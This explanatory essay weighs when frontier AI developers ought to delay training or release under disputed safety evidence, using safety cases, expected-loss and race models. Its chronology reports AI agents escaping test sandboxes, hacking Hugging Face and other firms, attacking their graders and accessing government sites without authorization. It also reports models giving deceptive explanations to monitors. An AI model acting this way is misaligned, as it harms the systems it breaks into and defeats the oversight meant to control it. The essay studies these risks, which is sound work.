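# Deciding whether to delay an AI deployment when the safety evidence is disputed

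## What is being decided when someone asks for an AI model to be held back?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The company that trains such a model, its developer, tests it for dangerous abilities and then decides whether to deploy it. Developers increasingly face requests to wait, and in the second half of 2026 these came from employees, rival chief executives, nonprofits and state governments. The people who know most about a model often disagree about whether it is dangerous, and the developer has to decide before they agree.

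In a hypothetical case, a developer has announced a model launch for next Tuesday. In one of the last tests, the model had to break into a mock company network, and it gained full control without human help in 3 of 40 runs. The safety team gives this result little weight because in all three runs the model found a password that the network's builders had left in a file by mistake. An outside tester replies that real networks are full of forgotten passwords and asks the developer to postpone the launch. The chief executive must answer by Friday.

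### What a developer can hold back

A developer asked to hold back a model has options other than postponing the launch. It can put off a training run, the long computation that produces a model. It can limit internal deployment, in which its own staff use the finished model, for instance to write code or help develop the next one. It can hold back external deployment, meaning release to customers and the public, or stage the release so that a few vetted users get access first. It can also launch the model without some of its features, or withdraw a model already on sale. Any of these counts as a delay if it concerns one model and lasts a limited time. A general slowdown is a slower pace or a halt across several developers, by agreement or by law.

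On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described four holds in one essay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press text published by WPXI, reports that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of a training run, from November to January for its next model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on two more. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers (filters that catch harmful requests) improved, and it had limited the internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. The fourth hold is an experiment in which the company will wait two weeks before using a new frontier model to help train later ones.

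Press reports confuse delaying a model's release with delaying the start of training. Johnson presents the six weeks as a hold on release, whereas the Associated Press describes a later start to training, as does *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN text carried by Scripps News. The difference matters because a later start to training does nothing about models that already exist, while a hold on release leaves the developer free to use the finished model in-house and to train the next one.

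The steps also differ in how easily a developer can take them back. Before a training run starts, there is nothing to undo. Training then produces weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief can copy. Internal use is easy to stop, but stopping it does not reverse what the model has already done. Johnson reports that over the summer of 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

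When customers reach a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can still tighten filters, ban users or shut the service down after release, though it can't undo harm already done. It loses this control with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model, run it privately and strip out its safeguards. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator found after release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually pulled it, but it still circulates widely. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reported that when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety tests, he said it was because nobody could take the model back once it was out.

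In the invented case, the model will run on the developer's servers, so a launch on Tuesday would be partly reversible. The chief executive could also block network-attack requests at launch or release the model only to vetted customers. The tester asked for a postponement, but the chief executive may be able to address the tester's concern without one.

### Who asks, and who decides

Staff are usually the first to ask, since they see the results first. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, describes a real episode similar to the invented one. In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. He ordered more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and the company released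 it slightly late. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced concerns, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026). Some employees now want more than a postponement. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the Axios report, which rests on more than two dozen sources, people at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether future frontier models should stay inside the companies, and whether to keep training new ones.

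External evaluators, who test a developer's models or review its safety arguments from outside the company, can also ask for a model to be held back. So can the signatories of open letters, who in 2023 requested a six-month pause in AI development. Rivals also ask each other. In September 2026, Amodei urged companies and governments to "pace the frontier", and Altman agreed within hours, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Companies that agree to such a request together take a legal risk. Within a week, a lawsuit claimed that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had illegally agreed to slow their AI development, ABC News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

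State officials and private groups have gone to court for the opposite purpose. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight lawsuits from other states followed. Among other things, they seek to stop the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports these actions alongside a suit by a group of nonprofits against five developers. The Florida motion was still pending at the time of the article. Heads of government have mostly worked by agreement; for example, several developers signed a commitment with President Donald Trump to police themselves.

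Almost all of these people need the developer to agree. Staff and letter-writers can try to persuade it, which works better with allies. Juliette Powell, a New York University professor who studies employee protests, says in TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting 'Right to Warn'* that open letters from employees achieve little without public support. Contracts can help or hinder them. Anthropic has agreed to give evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", while OpenAI, until a public row in May 2024, had departing staff sign agreements under which criticizing the company could reportedly cost them their vested shares. Company policies also depend on the developer choosing to follow them.

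Amodei wants laws that could compel a delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes his proposal. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it, and the authorities could block each of those steps. The United States would need new legislation to do this. For now, the outside tester in the invented case can argue with the chief executive but cannot overrule her.

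### The documents on the table

By Friday she will have several documents in front of her. The test results show 3 successes in 40 runs. The system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report on a model's tests and known risks that the developer publishes with it. The safety framework is the developer's published policy on which findings require which safeguards or a halt. Infobae reported in mid-2025 that Anthropic's framework sorted models into levels. A model at level 2 might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than an internet search. A model at level 3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make such a weapon, so it required stronger protections. If those were not ready, the company had to take a temporary measure, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing its launch.

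None of these documents explains why the findings add up to a model that is safe enough. That is the job of a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as an argument, laid out step by step and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system in one setting. It also has to justify the framework, by showing that a model below the framework's thresholds really is safe enough to deploy. For the invented model, a very small safety case might look like this:

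| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | Customers use the model through the developer's own service, with the misuse filter on. |
| Claim | The model cannot take over a well-run company network without expert help. |
| Argument | Apart from the stray password, the mock network is no harder to break into than a well-run real one. A model that fails there will fail on real networks too. |
| Evidence | The model failed in 37 of 40 runs. In the other 3 it used the stray password. |
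| Defeater | Well-run networks contain stray passwords too. If so, the 3 successes show what the model would do outside. |

A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim in the safety case. Writing out the dispute in these terms shows that it is narrow. The safety team and the tester agree on every number in the evidence but disagree about what real networks are like. Running the test again without the password would not settle that, but a firm that audits networks could probably do so before Friday.

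A full safety case has many such claims under one objective. In an illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer must show that the system has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues also assume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so an outside tester who asks for a delay doesn't have to prove that the system is dangerous.

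Safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly asked companies to follow fixed design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could obey every rule without examining the safety of the whole system. Britain extended safety cases to offshore oil after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. Defence and aerospace also use them, as do makers of self-driving cars more recently. Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, though most practitioners believe they are.

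Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI developers have borrowed the right part of safety engineering. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests before release are one step among many. AI developers tend to write safety cases when the model is finished and base them on its behaviour in tests. Such a case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision. It also comes late for anyone who might want a delay, because training is already over.

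Even the role of a safety case in the decision can be unclear. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims against their developers' wishes. Outside reviewers report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that they could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research. European Union guidance now requires developers to give their reasons for going ahead with a deployment, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes.

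### Why informed people dispute the evidence

Evidence is contested when informed people draw opposite conclusions from it or dispute its value. This happens with AI models for several reasons, and more testing helps with only some of them.

A test may miss an ability. It measures behaviour in the situations that the evaluators chose, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) puts it, and it does so in a limited number of runs. If the invented model had failed in all 40 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7% by the usual statistical standard (95% confidence). An attacker can also try more than once. At the observed rate of 3 in 40, ten independent attempts would give a 54% chance of at least one success. Users may also find better instructions or tools later, so the sketch by Buhl and colleagues adds a margin for a year of such improvements.

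A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for passing tests, and a capable model can learn to earn the reward without doing what the test was meant to check. Daily Sabah's summary of the Axios report adds that the most advanced internal systems at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly give deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. That account comes from unnamed insiders, and people outside the companies cannot check it. If the account is right, a clean test result could mean either that the model is harmless or that it recognised the test, and more clean results would not show which.

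The developer controls most of the safety evidence, because it runs most of the tests, writes the safety case and chooses what to publish. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its v3.2 model with a system card that mentioned no pre-release safety tests, and Transformer pointed out that readers could not tell whether the company had skipped them or run them without disclosing them. Good news is also hard for outsiders to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post about Anthropic's delayed training run, observes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Its author still believes that something was delayed, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Evaluators with employee-like access should make such claims easier to check, if they can publish what they find.

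The last source of dispute is how much risk to accept, and it would remain even if everyone had all the facts. The safety team and the outside tester could agree that the launch carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious attack and still disagree about whether to launch. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Amodei also thinks the present stretch is dangerous enough to slow down for. But he rejects a full stop, because he expects great benefits from AI and does not want authoritarian states to build it first, and he calls six weeks a substantial concession in a field where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, wrote that governments face the same difficulty,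 because rules that come too early may be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, while rules that come too late may mean living with a high level of risk.

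## How should a decision-maker weigh waiting against releasing?

The chief executive in the invented case can compare the expected loss from launching on Tuesday with the expected loss from waiting for another round of tests. Some disagreements between her safety team and the outside tester would not change the decision, and she can use the comparison to identify the ones that would, although it can't establish whether the model is dangerous.

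### The break-even risk

In this example, the model has a serious fault if it can take over a well-run company network without expert help. Comparing waiting with releasing requires six quantities. The values in the table are invented for illustration, and the costs could be in millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | Chance that the model has a serious fault | disputed |
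| L | Loss if the developer releases it with the fault | 1,000 |
| C | Cost of waiting | 10 |
| d | Chance that further testing finds a real fault, which the developer then fixes | 0.5 |
| f | Chance that further testing raises a false alarm about a sound model | 0.1 |
| K | Cost of a false alarm | 20 |

Releasing now costs pL on average. Waiting costs C whatever happens. If the model is faulty, further testing may miss the fault, which adds p(1 − d)L on average. If the model is sound, testing may raise a false alarm, which adds (1 − p)fK. The total for waiting is C + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fK, so waiting is the cheaper choice when

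pdL > C + (1 − p)fK

The left side is the average loss that further testing prevents, and the right side is the loss that the delay itself causes. With the invented values, the inequality is 500p > 10 + 2(1 − p), which holds when p is above about 2.4%. At a p of 5%, the total expected loss is 50 with release and 36.9 with waiting. At 1%, it is 10 with release and about 17 with waiting.

The chief executive therefore needs to know whether the risk is above or below 2.4%, but not its exact size. Two advisers who put it at 4% and 40% should both vote to wait. She also needs a test that could change her mind. If further tests can't find the fault, or if the launch will go ahead whatever they find, d is effectively zero and waiting only costs money.

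### How much a passed test should reassure her

Suppose everyone initially puts p, the probability that the model is faulty, at 5%, and the model then passes a new test that a sound model would pass 90% of the time. How reassuring this is depends on how often a faulty model would also pass, which the safety team estimates at 30%. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be faulty, and 15 of those would pass, along with 855 of the 950 sound ones. Of the 870 models that pass, 15 are faulty, so p falls to about 1.7% and the team votes to release.

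The outside tester thinks a faulty model would pass 90% of the time, as often as a sound one. Then 45 of every 900 passing models are faulty, so p stays at 5% and the tester votes to wait. The two sides reach opposite decisions even though they agree on the result, the starting risk and how bad each outcome would be. With these numbers, anyone who thinks a faulty model would pass more than 42% of the time should wait.

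A faulty model could pass that often if it recognised the test. Retries also make a pass weaker evidence that the model is sound. Suppose the model fails, the team makes a small change that leaves any fault in place, and the model then passes. Even if a faulty model passes only 30% of the time, p is about 11%, which is higher than before any testing. It rises because a sound model would rarely have failed the first test. Someone who hears only about the final pass would put p at 1.7%.

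In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models a much larger version of this problem, when to launch an AI far more capable than people, using weak safety tests. In his model, a system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe passes a test nine times in ten, and one with a 20% chance passes eight times in ten. One pass hardly distinguishes the two, though repeated failures do reveal a terrible system. He concludes that a decision-maker in this position should choose a rule in advance rather than a launch date, launching soon if the system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it fails.

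If the tester is right that a faulty model passes 90% of the time, more testing of the same kind would catch a fault only 10% of the time. Putting d = 0.1 into the formula raises the threshold to about 12%, so at 5% the chief executive should release. A critic who thinks the existing tests are worthless therefore has to propose a better one to justify waiting. In the invented case, the tester could propose the audit of real networks.

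### If a rival would release anyway

Now suppose a competitor is about to launch a similar model with the same weakness. If that company would cause 60% of the harm anyway, finding the fault in her own model saves the chief executive only 400 of the 1,000. The condition for waiting becomes 200p > 10 + 2(1 − p), and the threshold rises to about 5.9%. At 5%, she now releases, even though her model hasn't changed. Amodei discounts the benefit of waiting in a similar way when he argues that a full stop would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

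The 60% figure needs evidence as much as p does. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models open-weight releases, treats the value of withholding as dependent on whose access it delays. Withholding a model no longer keeps a capability from an attacker who has an adequate substitute. The paper therefore recommends that release reviews report what substitutes each kind of actor has. A rival's launch date alone doesn't show that its model has the same fault or equally weak filters.

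The discount also becomes self-fulfilling if the rival applies it too. Assume that both models have the fault or neither does, and that the same tests would find it in both. A faulty release by one company does 600 of harm, and by both does 1,000. Each company counts all the harm, whoever causes it, plus its own cost of waiting. At a p of 5%, the average costs to either company are:

| | Rival releases | Rival waits |
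| --- | --- | --- |
| Company releases | 50 | 40 |
| Company waits | 51.9 | 36.9 |

If each company expects the other to release, both release, and the loss is 50, compared with 36.9 if both had waited. This happens even though neither company is selfish or reckless. Each would prefer to wait if it were sure the other would too, so a promise that both believe would be enough to get them to wait.

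Competition for customers makes this harder. Suppose a company that releases alone takes business worth 5 from the one that waits. Releasing alone now costs 35 and waiting alone costs 56.9, so each company does better by releasing whatever the other does. Both release and again bear a cost of 50, but now a promise to wait won't help, since each would gain 1.9 by breaking it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the contest between rival economies in the same way, with whoever pauses alone losing relative security, so that both cut safety work to the minimum. In an early model by Armstrong and colleagues, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, companies cut safety to improve their chance of winning, which pushes their competitors to do the same.

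*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that the size of a catastrophe doesn't affect a player's choice between going first and letting a rival go first, because the catastrophe would hit every player whoever caused it. The players then race as if there were no risk. The formula above gives the same result when the rival would cause 100% of the harm, because the left side is then zero and no value of p justifies waiting.

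In other models, restraint can hold when the danger is high enough. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop safely earn 59 each, and two who both develop unsafely earn 68 each if they escape disaster. An unsafe player facing a safe one earns 121.6 if it escapes, and the safe player earns 5.4. If each player must either always play safe or always play unsafe, mutual safety is stable only when the risk of disaster is at least 51.5%, while mutual unsafe play is stable up to 92.1%. But two unsafe players do worse on average than two safe ones once the risk passes about 13%. Between 13% and 51.5%, both players would therefore be better off if both played safe, but mutual safety isn't stable. These percentages come from an artificial game and don't apply to real AI models, but the game shows that restraint can benefit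 everyone at a much lower level of risk than is needed for restraint to hold without enforcement.

A joint delay closes that gap if it changes what each side expects or gains. In the first table, each company only needs to see that the other is waiting. In the version with customers, the penalty for breaking the agreement has to exceed 1.9, so it probably has to be set by a law or a contract. Agreements between competitors also carry antitrust risk, as the lawsuit of September 2026 showed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, so inspection matters as well. The agreement also has to include whoever would otherwise do the harm. If a third developer outside it would cause 60% of the damage anyway, the threshold goes back to 5.9% for everyone inside.

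The companies' relative positions also matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a strategy for two firms in which the one behind always races. The leader advances a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. When the firms are level, both pause unless they are already too far past the safe point. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise describes a leader that may pause from a position of strength and a laggard that is tempted to cut corners. This reasoning suggests that a request for delay is more likely to succeed with the leader, provided its lead is real.

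### Precaution, and the option to stop later

The case for precaution depends on how far a developer can undo a release. If the chief executive could withdraw a faulty model fast enough to halve the loss, her threshold without the rival would be about 4.8% instead of 2.4%. She could not withdraw an open-weight model once it was released.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models this choice for a whole economy. Each sector can adopt a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the best course is to adopt slowly at first and speed up once a disaster looks improbable. This holds even for a planner who is not especially averse to risk, because slow adoption keeps more sectors able to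 switch back.

They also find that a faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption. If the potential damage grows with the technology's power, faster growth makes a disaster worse, while a short delay gives up little compared with the large benefits still to come. Private companies adopt too fast in their model because they bear only part of the damage. The invented developer has the same problem. If it would bear only a fifth of L, its break-even risk is about 12%, compared with 2.4% for society as a whole.

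Waiting also preserves an option, because a company that holds back today can still release next month. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting, as research and experience accumulate, from learning by doing, as the technology spreads and its effects show. They favour a cap on how fast a technology may scale up that a regulator loosens or tightens as evidence comes in.

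Waiting has little option value, though, if the missing information comes only from use. Gans (2024) makes this objection to Acemoglu and Lensman in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, citing harms such as lost jobs and misinformation, which a laboratory may never reveal. In his two-period model, wider adoption makes a hidden harm more likely to surface. Suppose the harm, if real, is ten times the benefit, and the later period counts almost as much as the earlier one. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI at any risk below 10%. Gans's payoffs imply that a planner who learns from use should adopt it fully up to a risk of about 18% if adoption is reversible, but only up to about 5% if it is irreversible.

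Gans's reply to the precautionary view is strong for harms that are visible, gradual and reversible, but weak for a model that could help someone break into a hospital's network, where the first clear signal might be the attack. Koh and Sanguanmoo side with him on one historical case, judging the 2023 open letter premature in hindsight because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from continued scaling. They wrote that in June 2026, before models from several companies escaped their test environments that summer, and their judgment looks less secure now.

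A staged release lets a developer learn something from real use at less risk. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares a public launch with one that gives the new model to defenders first and leaves attackers one generation behind. In its simulations, the defenders' welfare depended much more on the capability gap between the two sides than on how capable the models were. The head start helps only if the chosen users put their defences in place before attackers find a substitute. For the chief executive, releasing the model to vetted network-security firms could be better than either option in the formula.

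### The benefits that a delay postpones

C is easy to underestimate because a developer knows its own lost sales but can overlook the losses to users who would have benefited from the model. If including those losses raises C from 10 to 40, the threshold rises from 2.4% to about 8.4%, and at 5% she should release.

Bostrom takes this argument to its extreme. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette as critics often do, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so launching at once raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the threshold falls to 33%. *A simple model of AGI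 deployment risk* finds much lower thresholds, but it also concludes that risks of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept higher risks.

The 97% figure has drawn heavy criticism. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and predicted that people would still quote it in favour of speed. The reply was that the calculation isolates one part of a complicated question and isn't meant to settle it. The most important choice is whose interests to count. Bostrom counts only people alive today, but he notes that his earlier work, which counted future generations, showed that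 even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction.

Bostrom's fuller models also support short delays more than his main result suggests. When safety improves over time in these models, the best wait is often months or a few years. In many scenarios, the best time to pause is after the system is built but before it is fully deployed, when researchers can study the system itself. Waiting achieves little if safety work is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Bostrom also warns that a pause that comes too early may leave people unwilling to pause again, and that the work may move to less careful developers. These are reasons for caution about a general slowdown or a long halt, but they apply much less to a two-week hold on one product.

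### When nobody can defend a value for p

All of this assumes that p can be meaningfully estimated. An AI model has no long record of similar launches from which to count failures, and a critic can fairly say that multiplying an invented probability by a guessed loss only makes a hunch look precise. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes a closely related criticism of proposals to slow frontier AI. These proposals are meant to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and the delay short enough that no rival catches up, but both goals depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In the release decision, that uncertainty mainly affects d.

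Gan looks for guarantees that hold across a range of values. In his scenario, research must halve the danger about 5.8 times to get it under the ceiling. At the assumed productivity, and with all computing power devoted to safety, this takes at least 17.2 months. Development can last at most 30 months before a rival catches up. The danger can therefore be brought under the ceiling in time only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. A regulator can argue about whether productivity meets that lower bound without knowing its exact value. But the scenario still takes its danger levels from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose worked example puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development proceeds at full speed, and someone who rejects that number will not accept the guarantee either.

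Another response is to plan for the worst case. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) looks for rules that do best when the developer learns about the technology in the least helpful way, and finds that rules built on other assumptions can perform very badly. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their speed limit has the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer privately learns. Both approaches still need p, though. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator starts with a probability that the technology is harmful, and the method protects her only against not knowing the company's knowledge and motives.

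*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies a rule that suits the chief executive better, which is to choose the option with the smallest worst regret. Regret is the extra loss from a choice compared with the best alternative. Suppose her advisers can agree only that p lies between 1% and 10%. If she waits and p is 1%, her regret is about 7. If she releases and p is 10%, her regret is about 38. She should therefore wait, and her advisers don't have to settle on a single value of p.

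The range of p still has to exclude some values. If she allows everything from 0 to 100%, the worst regret is 12 for waiting and 490 for releasing, so she would wait however good the test results were. Putting the burden of proof on the developer, as Buhl and colleagues do, has the same weakness unless someone specifies in advance what evidence would be enough. The rule also doesn't settle the argument about rivals. If a competitor would cause 60% of the harm anyway, the worst regret over the range from 1% to 10% is about 10 for waiting and 8 for releasing, so she should launch on Tuesday. With these numbers, an hour spent checking the claim about the competitor could be more useful than another hour arguing about p.

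## Have AI companies held back models when asked, or when their own tests worried them?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to include every important developer and be verifiable by outsiders, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

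No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the question then was what anyone would do with the extra time. He argues that the models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In the break-even formula, this means setting d, the chance that a delay uncovers a fault the developer can fix, close to zero. Amodei has an interest in that answer, since he ran one of the laboratories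 that carried on. His answer also covers only research on the models themselves. The signatories also wanted time for audited safety rules, and Amodei's own 2026 proposals include independent audits.

### Holds before July 2026

The holds companies have announced since then are much smaller than the one in the letter. Anthropic postponed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 after a warning from its own safety team, and the hold ended within about a week, when further tests reassured the team.

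OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model in June 2025. Altman postponed it again in July, the week it was due, without setting a new date. Silicon UK reported that he wanted more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", but he cited no incident or failed test. Aidan Clark, who led the team, said they wanted to release a model they could be proud of "along every axis", so general quality may also have been a reason for the delay. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hurry, because DeepSeek's cheap open models had set off new competition that January.

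The hold ended on 5 August 2025, when OpenAI published the weights as gpt-oss. Before the release, OpenAI had trained a version of the model for biological and cyber misuse to see how far an attacker could get. It reported that even this version stayed below the "High" risk level in its safety framework. This was a better reason to proceed than another round of ordinary tests, because it addressed what users might do to the weights after release, when nobody could recall them.

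Anthropic's longest known hold was of a model called Mythos. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that the company had held it back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. In April, Anthropic had called the model too dangerous for the public. An unauthorized group got access on the day of that announcement, so the hold limited access to Mythos but did not restrict it to the people Anthropic had chosen.

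OpenAI also paused internal use of a model it built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that staff had been using the model under supervision when they saw unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI turned these failures into new tests, trained the model to keep to its instructions over longer sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions. It then replayed a small set of the earlier sessions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then gave staff limited access to the model again.

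Few companies have described a pause in this much detail. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong, what it changed and which result persuaded it to restart, although it chose the sessions and judged the result itself. Limited internal use had also given it information that no pre-deployment test had, which supports Gans's point that some faults appear only in use. OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026 and announced a much more serious failure the next day.

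### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, detected an intruder in its data-processing systems. About a week later, OpenAI announced that the intruder was its own AI, which had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models had broken out of a controlled test environment and had also hacked four other services. METR later counted about 700 agents involved. Amodei stresses that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, and that they also tried to hack the program that graded their work.

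OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber abilities in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The August training pause was therefore caused by both a real break-in and a worrying internal finding about a different model.

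On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests went ahead. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after isolating risky jobs more strictly and extending its monitoring, which had previously covered the runs it considered most dangerous but not every run in which a model used tools. If the monitors now flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

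In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. By the time the company stopped anything, the trouble had reached another company's systems.

A second failure followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it and paused training of its most capable models, promising to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Beaumont links the pause to other incidents OpenAI had just disclosed, in which agents went beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization.

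OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. Those flaws had let the agents get out, move between systems and reach the live internet. One was in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

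These discoveries are good evidence that the 11-day pause was useful. Without it, OpenAI might have gone on training its most capable models in environments that similar agents could escape. But the decision to restart was OpenAI's own. METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. They said on 22 October that they had not verified the fixes OpenAI reported to them.

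Anthropic found similar failures in its own records. On 30 July it announced that a staff review of 141,000 test runs had found that Claude, its family of models, had hacked three organizations. Its share prospectus later described four models escaping their test environments, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, an error during tests with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet.

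Anthropic responded by suspending some pre-release cyber tests and pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks a model trains on. When it disclosed these steps in August, the company described the training pause as several weeks long. Suspending the tests also left Anthropic with less information about how well a new model could hack.

Meta and Google also had incidents, but KTVU's chronology includes no training pause at either company. Meta said on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test. Google disclosed on 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

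### Astra and the autumn delays

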